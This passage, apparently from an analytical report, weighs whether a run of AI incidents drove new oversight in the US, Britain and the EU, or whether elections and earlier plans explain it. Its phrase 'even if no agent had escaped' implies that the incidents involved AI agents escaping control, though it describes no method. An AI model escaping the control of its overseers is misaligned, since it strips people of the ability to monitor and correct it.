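The incidents happened in the months before an election, when AI had become unpopular for other reasons too. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and protesters complained about noise and electricity bills. WilmerHale also lists job losses and children's use of chatbots among the issues that candidates raised. Trump announced the accord five weeks before the vote, when he had a reason to look active on AI even if no agent had escaped. Comparing oversight before and after the incidents therefore cannot isolate their effect.

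Britain and the EU faced many of the same incidents without a general election that autumn. The British government promised more money for its testing institute and a duty to report serious AI incidents, and the EU used its new powers to question the companies. This is some evidence that the incidents had an effect of their own, but it is weak because Britain's new prime minister already wanted an international agreement on AI, and the EU's powers took effect on a date set two years earlier.
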